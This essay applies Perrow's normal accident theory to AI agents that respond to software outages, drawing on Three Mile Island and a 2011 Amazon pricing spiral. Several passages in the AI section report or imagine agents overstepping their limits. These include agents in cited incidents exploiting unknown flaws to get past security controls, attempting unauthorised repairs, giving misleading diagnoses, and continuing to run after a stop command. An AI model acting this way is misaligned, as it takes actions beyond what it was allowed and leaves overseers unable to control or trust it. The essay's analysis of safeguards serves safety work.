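# Tight coupling and interactive complexity in systems that use AI agents

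## What Perrow meant by a normal accident

Many organizations now let AI agents make decisions. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions without a person choosing each one. Whether there is still time to catch an agent's mistake depends as much on the system around the agent as on the agent itself. The relevant features of that system are how fast a change in one part forces changes elsewhere and whether anyone can tell what is happening.

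*Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, argues that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and leave no time to recover. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed this theory, known as normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, then looked for the same pattern in chemical works, ships, aircraft, dams and space missions. None of the accidents retold below involved AI, but the argument is about how parts connect, whatever the parts are. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), an encyclopedia article, later suggested global financial markets and software failures as new candidates.

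### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, used two separate loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boiled the water in the secondary loop. The steam drove the turbine. Because the turbine's blades were finely machined, the secondary water had to be very pure, and it ran through a cleaning unit called the condensate polisher.

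On March 28, 1979, perhaps a cupful of water leaked from the polisher's seals. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Perrow's book, the leak probably set off a false control signal. Two pumps in the secondary loop then stopped, the turbine shut down, and heat no longer left the core by its usual route.

Emergency pumps started feeding the secondary loop. An operator checked that they were running, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance staff had closed two days before and never reopened. Two lights on the control panel might have revealed this, but a repair tag hung over one of them, and eight minutes passed before anyone found the closed valves. Meanwhile, the chain reaction had shut down automatically, but the reactor kept producing heat because fission products go on decaying for days. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief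 valve opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open when it was signaled to close, while a light on the panel indicated that it had closed. All four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) had begun to affect the plant within thirteen seconds.

The relief valve had failed once before at the same reactor, when the control room had no easy way to tell whether it was open, so the plant added an inexpensive indicator light. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the light showed only whether a signal had been sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Operators could have checked it against readings from the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so nobody could trust those readings. Coolant ran out for 140 minutes, and the total loss was about 32,000 gallons, a third of the core's capacity.

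The operators then made the decision that investigators later blamed them for most. High-pressure injection pumps had come on to flood the core with cold water, and the operators cut them back to about half. They were worried about the pressurizer, a surge tank that normally holds water in its lower half and steam above. The steam cushions the pipes against shock. If the tank fills with water, the cushion is lost and pipes may break, so standard procedure was to keep it from filling. The instruments showed pressure falling in the core and rising in the pressurizer, a combination that an official of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, called "a mysterious performance." No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, and steam forming there had distorted the indirect readings, which suggested that there was plenty of water. By cutting back the pumps to protect the pressurizer,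 the operators worsened a water shortage in the core that they didn't know about.

Perrow argues that the crew acted reasonably in cutting back the pumps, and he has evidence for this. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same valve failure and had also cut back the pumps. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and wrote a memo against the practice, but colleagues held it up for months because some of the firm's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. The company sent the warning out after Three Mile Island. The new instructions then proved dangerous at another plant and ended up closer to the old ones. A member of the President's Commission on the accident pointed out that an operator has to decide about the pumps before he can know which kind of leak he has.

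The Commission nonetheless named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, instead blamed the equipment design, the way the panel presented information, the procedures and the training. The plant was also not well run. Perrow concedes that people at every level of the company seem not to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and critics have since argued that bad management fully explains the accident. Perrow claims that a conscientious company would also have had such an accident eventually. Because this claim is counterfactual, Three Mile Island can illustrate it but not prove it.

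More than half the core melted at Three Mile Island. The crew had formed a picture of the problem within minutes, and they either fitted each new reading into it or blamed a faulty instrument. So many alarms were sounding that they switched some off, and the computer printout fell an hour and a half behind. By Perrow's account, the whole core might have melted if an extra person with no stake in the first diagnosis had not arrived about two hours in and seen what the crew had missed.

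### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow drew two properties out of the episode. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or hidden ways. Perrow's table gives eight marks of it:

- parts sit close together although they belong to different stages of the process;
- several components depend on one shared component, so that a single failure reaches all of them;
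- subsystems connect with one another;
- few substitutions are possible;
- effects feed back into their own causes;
- controls have several functions and interact;
- information about the state of the system is indirect;
- nobody fully understands the process.

A system with the opposite features is linear. Its parts affect one another in the order of production, or at least in plain sight.

Proximity is the least obvious of these marks. Perrow illustrates it with a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, that grazed a sunken wreck on its way up the Mississippi. The wreck stood a foot or so too high, and it gashed the tanker where an oil tank happened to adjoin the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated, was ignited by a spark and exploded. No designer had connected the cargo to the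 engine, but oil leaked from one to the other because they were close together.

Complexity in Perrow's sense is a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear. According to *Book Review*, the systems most at risk may have 90 percent linear interactions, while others have 99 percent. Complexity also has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classifies fighter plane production as linear and a university as complex.

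In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little time or room to intervene. Slack and buffers reduce tight coupling. Slack is spare time, capacity, staff or stock that lets a system absorb a fault. A buffer sits between two steps, as a queue, a delay or an approval does, and keeps a fault in one from immediately reaching the next. Perrow's table lists six marks of tight coupling, written here as questions.

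| Question | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Can processing wait? | No | Yes |
| Is the order of steps fixed? | Yes | No, people can rearrange it |
| Is there more than one method? | No, only one reaches the goal | Yes |
| How much slack is there in supplies, equipment and staff? | Little | Enough to waste some |
| Where do buffers and backups come from? | Designers must build them in beforehand | Some turn up by chance |
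| Can people find substitutes? | Few, and only planned ones | Yes, often on the spot |

The last two rows concern recovery. People can improvise unplanned backups in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on what the designers thought of. Even at Three Mile Island, though, the staff managed to cool the core with two pumps that were never meant for it; one soon failed and the other ran for days. Perrow warns that designers of loosely coupled systems who expect luck and improvisation to save them tend to leave out quite obvious safety devices.

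Another drawback of loose coupling is that the slack that absorbs faults also absorbs warnings about them. In Perrow's phrase, "loose coupling muffles warnings," as the Davis-Besse memo shows. Each plant was tightly coupled inside, but the industry was a loose collection of utilities, builders, laboratories and regulators, and a warning could sit for more than a year in any one of them. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the agency had no reasonable way of analyzing them. Connecting all these organizations tightly would have overwhelmed them with signals.

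A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow used them as the two axes of a chart and placed about two dozen activities on it. Here is the chart with one example for each cell.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what will happen next but may be unable to prevent it in time. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher, or delay or reverse a mistaken decision. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A nuclear plant has both the dam's lack of time and the university's unplanned interactions, and Perrow expects normal accidents in systems with this combination.

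Perrow placed these systems by judgment rather than measurement. He puts power grids with dams among the linear systems, not with nuclear plants. A system's placement can also change. Perrow describes air traffic control as having become less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes for aircraft were technically feasible.

### Inherent, and usually rare

A normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, happens when several failures interact in a way that nobody designing or running the system had foreseen. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected path. Both kinds start with something breaking. Even an accident that involves many broken parts and kills many people is a component failure accident if the designers had anticipated the sequence.

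By this standard, the most famous disasters of the 1980s were not system accidents. Perrow examines the Challenger space shuttle, the gas release at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and concludes that designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every one. He thought system accidents were also rare among smaller events. American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year, according to *Book Review*, and Perrow classed about 90 percent of them as incidents, in which the disruption stayed within one part or unit. He thought 5 or 10 percent of the rest might be system accidents, or between 15 and 30 a year across the industry.

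Perrow used "normal" to express "an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency." As he put it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." An accident is normal for a system if the system's structure makes it possible and no amount of care can remove the possibility, even if the accident takes decades to happen. Catastrophes are rarer still, because the accident has to coincide with other bad luck. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 toxic releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential to kill, but the wind, the nearby population and the other conditions never combined as they had in India.

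Perrow was less careful about frequency in his 1981 article. He counted at least sixteen earlier accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power and told readers to expect "about sixteen more in the next five years." That forecast could be checked, but the book's claim is harder to test because a long run without accidents does not contradict it.

The word "foreseen" is also a problem, because someone had foreseen the mechanism of the Three Mile Island accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had described it in a memo that reached the NRC in November 1977 and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, the following April. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterward, when investigators know which one of thousands to look for, and that the operators could not have used this one without first knowing what sort of accident they were in. That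 seems right for the operators, but it is less convincing for the manufacturer, which had both the memo and the Davis-Besse accident in its files.

### Safety devices that add interactions

Perrow objects to adding more safeguards to catch the failures that existing ones miss, because each safeguard is another part that can fail in its own ways and that connects to everything else. He relies on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers added duplicate components to guard against shared failures and that the added complexity was the main source of such failures.

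The indicator light at Three Mile Island is one example. Another is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a safety committee insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet metal. According to *Book Review*, the piece did not appear on the blueprints. The flow of liquid sodium coolant tore it loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the flow, and part of the core overheated and melted. Perrow classifies this accident as a component failure. On one of the Ranger moon probes, a short circuit in a testing device had drained the power supply by the time the craft arrived.

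A false missile alarm at NORAD, the North American air defense command, began in a device that only carried messages. To confirm that its lines to the command posts were open, NORAD continuously sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and the zero became a 2. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff knew what they had told the equipment to send, but headquarters had no monitors to show what had actually gone out. The Three Mile Island light had the same fault. The staff still rejected the alarm in under three minutes, because neither the satellites nor the radars had picked up any missiles.

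That ending counts against the stronger readings of Perrow's claim. Redundancy caused the alarm, but redundancy that shared nothing with the faulty channel also exposed it. Perrow's examples show that safety devices can cause accidents, but not that they cause more accidents than they prevent. Settling that question would require counting the accidents that never happened.

### Local discretion and central control

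Perrow's other claim is about authority. He argues that when interactions are complex, the people closest to the equipment need freedom to act on what they find, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Tight coupling, he says, requires central control, because events move fast along fixed paths, only the top of the organization sees the whole, and there is no time for discussion or for operators to use their own methods. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements at once.

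The two also conflict in practice. Suppose a plant's manual directs operators to leave the injection pumps on. If they must obey without question, the rule protects the core when the manual covers the accident they face. If they may use their judgment, they can save the plant when the manual doesn't cover the accident, but they can also repeat what the crew did at Three Mile Island. Perrow found that operators in chemical plants overrode the central automatic controls to isolate and shut down sections by hand. He tried to design an organization that could manage both, and reports that "we could not find a way to have both." Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous systems for years with very few serious accidents, dispute this.

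He also noticed that designers and managers usually favor central control, and that the risky systems he studied fairly consistently had too much of it.

### Coupling as a quantity of time

Perrow's six marks describe tight coupling but don't measure how tight it is. A workable measure is the time margin, which is the time before serious harm occurs minus the time needed to notice the fault, decide on a response and carry it out.

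time margin = time to harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If the result is negative, the harm comes before people can respond. The two halves of the formula correspond roughly to Perrow's two properties. Tight coupling shortens the time to harm, while interactive complexity lengthens the time people need to notice the problem and decide what to do, since they have to work out a situation that none of them has met before. The combination is therefore much worse than either property alone, and it helps either to lengthen the time to harm or to shorten the time people need to notice and decide.

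Perrow reports that the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox design, could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply. The crew needed eight minutes to find the closed valves. If the harm to avoid is the steam generators drying out, the margin was roughly minus five minutes at best, without counting any time to decide or act. (Drying out does not yet damage the core, but it removes the normal means of cooling it.) Davis-Besse involved the same valve and the same mistake, but the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, so there was far less heat to remove, and the operators found the open valve before it did any harm.

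The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines the grace period as the time during which a safety function is assured "without the necessity of personnel action" after an incident or accident. It corresponds to the first term of the formula, the time to harm when nobody does anything. A figure for the grace period is meaningful only once engineers have specified which accidents they are considering and how much radiation they will accept outside the plant. The IAEA advises against the looser phrase "walkaway safe," partly because it might suggest that the staff could actually walk away.

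Grace periods differ greatly between designs. Babcock & Wilcox's reactor allowed two or three minutes, while Perrow gives 15 minutes for one reactor from another firm and 30 for a second. Babcock & Wilcox accepted the short time as part of a design that let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped. This saved the utility expensive shutdowns, but the company gave up that advantage after the accident. Newer plants allow days. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, part of its 2004 safety evaluation of the AP1000 reactor, cites an industry standard under which passive safety systems should work for 72 hours without operator action or offsite help. Another NRC document quotes the AP1000's specification, under which the reactor should remain safely shut down for 72 hours even if the ordinary power supplies both on and off the site have failed.

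Perrow's figures are for how long one component takes to dry out and the NRC's are for how long whole safety systems can perform, so they are not quite comparable. Still, eight minutes spent looking for a closed valve would use up about 0.2% of 72 hours. The designers gained this time largely by using passive systems, which rely on natural forces, the properties of materials and stored energy, with no outside power. The IAEA also mentions large thermal inertia, meaning that a plant heats up slowly, as a source of delay. Passive parts can still break, but when they work, the staff have three days to find out what went wrong before other equipment may have to refill the passive systems or take over the cooling.

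## Whether AI agents remove slack or add it

The designers of newer reactors widened the time margin by lengthening the time to harm. Some software companies are trying to widen it by shortening the response time, giving AI agents part of the work of noticing a fault, deciding what to do and doing it. When an online service misbehaves, monitoring software usually alerts an engineer on call, who searches the logs and recent changes for a cause and then restarts a service, reverses a change or reroutes traffic. *Claude on call*, a paper from Anthropic, describes how the company has its own AI model, Claude, check every relevant alert first, using criteria in a text file to determine whether to page the engineer or let the problem wait until morning.

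An agent that only sorts alerts gives engineers more time, but one that also repairs the service may leave them with less, because it can change the system faster than they can follow. Writers who apply Perrow's theory to AI mostly expect agents to leave engineers with less time.

### The case that AI makes normal accidents likelier

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, thought it plausible that many uses of AI would be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. The argument is based largely on opacity. Nobody can fully predict how a neural network will behave, or easily tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Operators may not know what a near miss would look like, so they may get few warnings before a serious accident. The other reason is speed, which leaves little time to stop an error even when a person is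 supervising.

Maas also describes where the argument is weaker. When an algorithm advises a court on a sentence, the court still moves at its own pace, so officials have some time to notice a wrong output. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons. Competition removes both the time to catch errors and the shared interest in safety. On a battlefield or in a fast market, whoever waits for a human check may lose to someone who doesn't.

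The defense analyst Paul Scharre has used the term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates because rival automated systems react to each other in unexpected ways. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that automation can tighten coupling by removing the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to intervene. The paper mostly covers rule-based automation, which does not learn. At the start of the Iraq War in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the "highest" confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and reported a malfunction.

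Both systems had a person in the chain as a buffer, which worked only when that person was willing to doubt the machine. The same applies to AI agents that ask for approval. Unlike those systems, an agent can give reasons for its request, and plausible reasons may make it harder to doubt.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, are more concerned with direct links between programs. They placed the AI of the time near universities on Perrow's chart, as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected future AI to move toward nuclear plants on the chart as companies connected models to each other and to equipment, such as a language model to a car's brakes and steering. They also noted that models were losing internal checks. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and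 engineers could put a sanity check after each one. A modern network does the whole job at once, so there is no intermediate point at which to stop an error.

Their examples of harm are less convincing as normal accidents. In one, a translation system mistranslated "Good morning" as "Attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. A single program failed and people acted on its output, which by Perrow's definition is a component failure accident. They also present Chernobyl as the disaster that proved Perrow right, though Perrow did not count it as a normal accident.

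Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that the larger the role AI plays in a system, the less its operators understand the system and the more normal accidents it will have. Their best illustration comes from the control engineering of the 1970s and 1980s and involves no modern AI. Engineers had begun to use adaptive controllers, which continually estimate how the equipment behaves and adjust themselves to match. While the equipment ran steadily, a controller received too little varied information to estimate well, and its estimates drifted. After a long calm, it would suddenly set the equipment oscillating. The oscillation supplied the missing information, so the estimates recovered and the equipment settled down. A simple thermostat can't fail this way because it makes no estimates, and an operator who had never heard of the effect could not make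 sense of the oscillation.

Williams and Yampolskiy are also wary of asking an AI system to explain its failures. They argue that a system that reports only that something is wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. Misleading explanations are a particular risk in outage response, where much of an agent's output is written diagnosis.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the argument to groups of AI systems. It sorts their failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and its seven risk factors include network effects and destabilizing dynamics. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how such failures could happen even when one organization runs every agent. An error can pass through several agents before a person has time to step in. Copies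 of the same agent share its flaws, so they are more likely to all fail together than a staff of independent people. Reviewers also get so many requests for approval that they wear down and approve by reflex.

The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents. Agents working for different employees could also affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase. These interactions fit Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well because nobody planned them. So as of mid-2026, the move toward tight coupling that Bianchi and colleagues forecast had only partly happened.

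### What an agent does to each mark of tight coupling

Some of the same writers allow that AI could add slack instead. Horowitz and colleagues think good automation could give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis, and Maas ends by asking whether newer AI could reliably monitor other AI. Perrow's six marks of tight coupling help to separate the two effects, though only by reasoning, because nobody in this debate offers measurements.

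*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes outage agents that would run thousands of cheap checks, dismiss false alarms, investigate real faults, fix what they could, and page an engineer only when they got stuck. Boris Tane is a software engineer who is building a company on the idea.

An investigation shouldn't wait, and an agent that starts within seconds saves the time an engineer would spend waking up and logging in. The repair can often wait a few minutes for someone to check it. Tane's essay is ambiguous about whether it would. The text describes the only valid result of an investigation as a proposed code change, which an engineer accepts or rejects, but the accompanying diagram also allows a fix by "automation." An automatic fix would remove the buffer that the engineer's review provides between diagnosis and repair.

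Agents make the order of steps more flexible. Engineers often follow a runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of fault, while an agent can test several explanations at once and pursue whichever fits. But it may also rearrange steps whose order protects the system, such as testing a change before releasing it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every privileged action, not just at the start of the task.

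An agent also gives the company a second way to diagnose outages, alongside its engineers, but this helps only if the two fail independently. If the same model wrote the faulty code, reviewed it and then investigates the outage, it may miss the same thing three times. Even different models can share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that people who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to take over from it. If that happens to the engineers, the company has only the agent to rely on. Partly for this reason, Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people.

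Tane's case is strongest on slack in staffing. Companies set their alert thresholds high because each page takes an engineer's attention, so they ignore weak signals, such as the slowest responses getting 3 percent slower. If agents make attention plentiful, a company can investigate all of these signals.

The slack may not last. Tane reports that teams using coding agents find their pace limited by how fast a person can work out what broke. If agents remove that limit, teams will probably use up the spare attention by releasing changes faster until they reach another one. Agents can also use up other kinds of slack. Reid and colleagues imagine a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent draws on it freely, the allowance runs out well before the reset, and all their tasks stall.

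Agents most threaten the buffers that exist by chance. When an office closes for the night or an engineer reads a request twice, the delay is unplanned, so people are unlikely to notice when an agent removes it. The court's slow pace in Maas's example was also "a basic feature of the assemblage" rather than a deliberate safety measure. Once such a delay is gone, the company has to build one on purpose. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen that asks the user before the system acts. Reid and colleagues propose a cap on how many decisions each reviewer handles. When requests exceed the cap, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

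Agents have the most to offer in finding substitutes. In the SE Radio podcast interview *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), Yildiz argues that rule-based runbooks can't cope with new kinds of incident. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Google's *AI in SRE* similarly says that the company's own fixed automation can no longer fully handle the complexity of its services. An agent that can reason about an unfamiliar failure might find a substitute that nobody planned. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has been testing agents that detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. But a substitute also creates a new connection. The healthy hardware takes on work its engineers may not have expected, and if it is already busy, the extra work can overload it.

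An outage agent therefore tends to loosen coupling where recovery requires improvisation and tighten it where safety depended on people being slow. The six marks leave out the complexity the agent adds.

### Tane's proposal and Hochstein's reply

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, discusses that complexity in a reply to Tane, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents. The argument starts from Ashby's law, the principle in control theory that a controller must be more complex the more states it has to handle. An agent is complex enough to deal with faults that no runbook covers, but the same complexity makes its behavior hard for people to predict. Hochstein cites a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference about security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, another AI company. The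 agents involved had pursued their goals in ways no reasonable employee would, exploiting previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls.

Tane expects an agent to page an engineer when it encounters something new. Hochstein fears that it will try a repair first and make the problem worse. The engineers would then face a fault that was already too hard for the agent, in a system the agent had since changed, and they might also have to contend with its further repair attempts. They disagree largely about whether an agent can recognize that a problem is beyond its ability before it acts.

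In an invented example, a fault will do serious harm after 60 minutes and engineers need 40 minutes to find and repair it, which leaves a margin of 20 minutes. An agent that repairs the fault in 5 minutes raises the margin to 55. An agent that investigates for 15 minutes, changes nothing and then pages the engineers cuts it to 5. If the agent instead spends those 15 minutes on failed repairs, and the engineers then need 70 minutes to undo the changes and repair the fault, the margin is minus 25. Of the 45 minutes lost, 30 come from the agent's changes and 15 from the delay. A company could avoid the delay by paging an engineer as soon as the agent starts, but its engineers would lose the undisturbed nights that Tane promises.

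This favors giving an agent permission to read everything and change little, which is roughly how Tane advises teams to begin. The agent could read the logs, metrics and recent releases, and would post its diagnosis before any engineer looked at the alert. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent that has wider permissions, revoke its access and reverse its actions. A stop command also has to reach any other agents that the first one has started, or they may keep running.

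Even an agent that makes no changes to the system can mislead engineers. Tane wants it to hand over its evidence "already assembled," which saves time when the diagnosis is right. When the diagnosis is wrong, the engineers start with a mistaken idea of the problem, which can be hard to abandon, as it was for the crew at Three Mile Island. A company could guard against this by having one engineer look at the raw data before reading the agent's account.

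### What evidence would favor each side

Neither Tane nor Hochstein gives a success rate for outage agents. Reid and colleagues say that real-world data on agent failures of all kinds is scarce. Incident databases mostly capture harms that have already become public, and companies have a reason not to disclose failures that could hurt their reputations.

Tane proposes a test in which a team picks its noisiest alert, "the one everyone acks without reading" ("acks" means acknowledges), and has an agent diagnose it every time it fires. After two weeks, the team counts how often its engineers concluded something the agent had not. This would show whether agents can take over routine false alarms, but it tests only the easiest cases, which Hochstein already agrees agents can handle.

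Yildiz's team tests new models on harder material by replaying recordings of real investigations. Replays can show whether a model finds the known cause, but they are less useful for judging repairs, because a recording doesn't show how the system would have responded to a different action. To judge repairs, a company has to cause a fault and observe what happens. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults such as corrupted messages, delayed responses or contradictory tool results into a realistic copy of the whole system, and measuring whether the system contains each fault, amplifies it or recovers.

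A high success rate wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, and engineers resolve 95 of them in half an hour each and the other five in two hours each. Agents then cut the 95 to five minutes each, but their failed repairs stretch the other five to ten hours each. The agents succeed 95 percent of the time and the typical incident is a sixth as long, but incidents still total about 58 hours a year, and 50 of those hours now come from five long outages.

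The strongest evidence for Tane's side would therefore come from records of the incidents that agents fail to solve. If engineers resolve these at least as fast as they resolved similar incidents before agents were introduced, the agents are adding slack. Tane's case would also be stronger if companies kept their engineers in practice and their approval steps in place as the agents improved.

Hochstein's view would be stronger if investigators found that an agent's own repair was one of several interacting failures, particularly if each part, including the agent, had passed its tests. It would also be stronger if many copies of an agent made the same wrong repair at once, or if reviewers approved faulty changes that testers had planted. The strongest evidence would be that the worst outages grew longer while the average outage got shorter. A company that watched only its average would mistake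 this for progress.

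## Two pricing programs and a $23.7 million book, 2011

Online sellers let programs set their prices long before engineers let AI agents repair servers, so pricing has a longer record of automated decisions reacting to one another. In the best-known case, in April 2011, two booksellers' programs that used fixed rules rather than AI drove the Amazon price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, up to $23,698,655.93.

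Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the listing when his lab wanted another copy. As Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the book was out of print, and Amazon had 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones starting at $1,730,045.91. Eisen thought the prices were a joke. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by evening the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57.

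Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pricing rules. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. When a mathematics mailing list reposted Eisen's account, a reader named Adam Goucher checked the ratios and found them constant to about one part in a million.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. It therefore charged 27 percent more than profnath to cover the cost, and relied on its far larger number of good reviews to attract buyers. Neither seller had given its program a reasonable maximum price for the book.

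### Loop gain and the length of a cycle

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. Above 1, the disturbance grows. Here the loop gain is the product of the two sellers' multipliers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each cycle therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when Eisen's lab first saw it, and ten cycles multiplied it by 10.8, to $23.7 million. If the price had started at an ordinary level of around $135, reaching $23.7 million would have taken 51 cycles, so the increases may have continued for seven weeks before either seller looked.

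The price peaked on April 18. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Someone had corrected the price but not the rules. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on April 23, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) gives a price of $976.98 on April 25. Six daily cycles from $134.97 would have raised the price only to about $560, so by then either the programs were running more often or one of the rules had changed.

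The number of cycles before a price passes some limit is

cycles = ln(limit ÷ starting price) ÷ ln(loop gain)

The price takes 38 cycles to rise from $134.97 to $1 million. With a smaller gain of 1.01 per cycle, it would take 896 cycles. The time this takes in either case depends on how often the programs run.

| One cycle takes | Gain of 1.268 | Gain of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 38 days | About 2½ years |
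| An hour | 38 hours | 37 days |
| A second | 38 seconds | 15 minutes |

A bookseller who checks prices every Monday would catch the daily spiral with weeks to spare. If the same pricing rules ran once a second, that bookseller would be too late, and so would someone watching a screen who needed a minute to understand what was happening. Programs that trade in financial markets can form similar loops, with cycles far shorter than a second.

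### When prices settle

Most programs that react to each other's prices don't run away. Suppose each seller sets its price at *k* times the rival's price raised to a power *e*:

p₁ = k₁ × p₂^e₁

p₂ = k₂ × p₁^e₂

The power is the strength of the response. At a power of 0.9, a seller raises its price by about 0.9 percent when the rival raises its own by 1 percent. After a full cycle, a small disturbance of 1 percent has become one of e₁ × e₂ percent. If the product of the two powers is below 1 (and neither is negative), the disturbance shrinks on every trip and the prices settle. Taking logarithms gives the level at which the second seller's price comes to rest:

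ln p₂ = (ln k₂ + e₂ × ln k₁) ÷ (1 − e₁ × e₂)

For example, suppose prices are in hundreds of dollars, the booksellers' multipliers are unchanged, and both powers are lowered to 0.9. The product of the powers is then 0.81, and bordeebook's price settles at about $350 wherever it starts.

Both booksellers used a power of exactly 1, which makes the denominator zero, so there is generally no resting price. Prices climb without end if k₁ × k₂ is above 1 and fall toward zero if it is below 1. The book's price would have slowly fallen if bordeebook had added less than about 0.17 percent to profnath's price.

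A cap on one seller's price would have stopped both prices from climbing, without any change to the pricing rules. Suppose profnath had told its program never to charge more than $150. Starting from the reset, profnath's price would go to $134.74 and bordeebook's to $171.20. Profnath's would then stop at $150 and bordeebook's at $190.59. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells pricing software, told CNN that ceilings and floors would easily have prevented the episode and that leaving them out was "a very basic mistake." The loop would still push the price to the cap, so someone has to choose a sensible one.

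### Why the book harmed nobody

Anyone who needed the book could get a used copy for $35.54, and the worst that either bookseller suffered was a lost sale. Shoppers' ability to decline the purchase was an unplanned buffer between the wrong price and any damage.

The case therefore fits only part of Perrow's theory. It showed interactive complexity on a tiny scale, because the two rules interacted in a way that neither seller had foreseen, and neither could see the other's rule. But the coupling was loose, with a day between steps and no one obliged to act on the result. No accident followed, and nothing had failed unless the two missing price caps count as failures.

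A price that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because people rush to act on it. On Friday, December 12, 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., the repricing program RepricerExpress, which was also ordinary automation, cut thousands of items on Amazon's UK site to as little as one penny. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* describes how Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of it when a competitor telephoned. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. He took his store offline at once, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 worth of orders as dispatched. Stephen Palmer, who had sold 59 mobile phones for a penny each, said it was "very hard to put a human being into the process." Amazon's warehouse marked the order as dispatched 24 hours after he had called to stop it.

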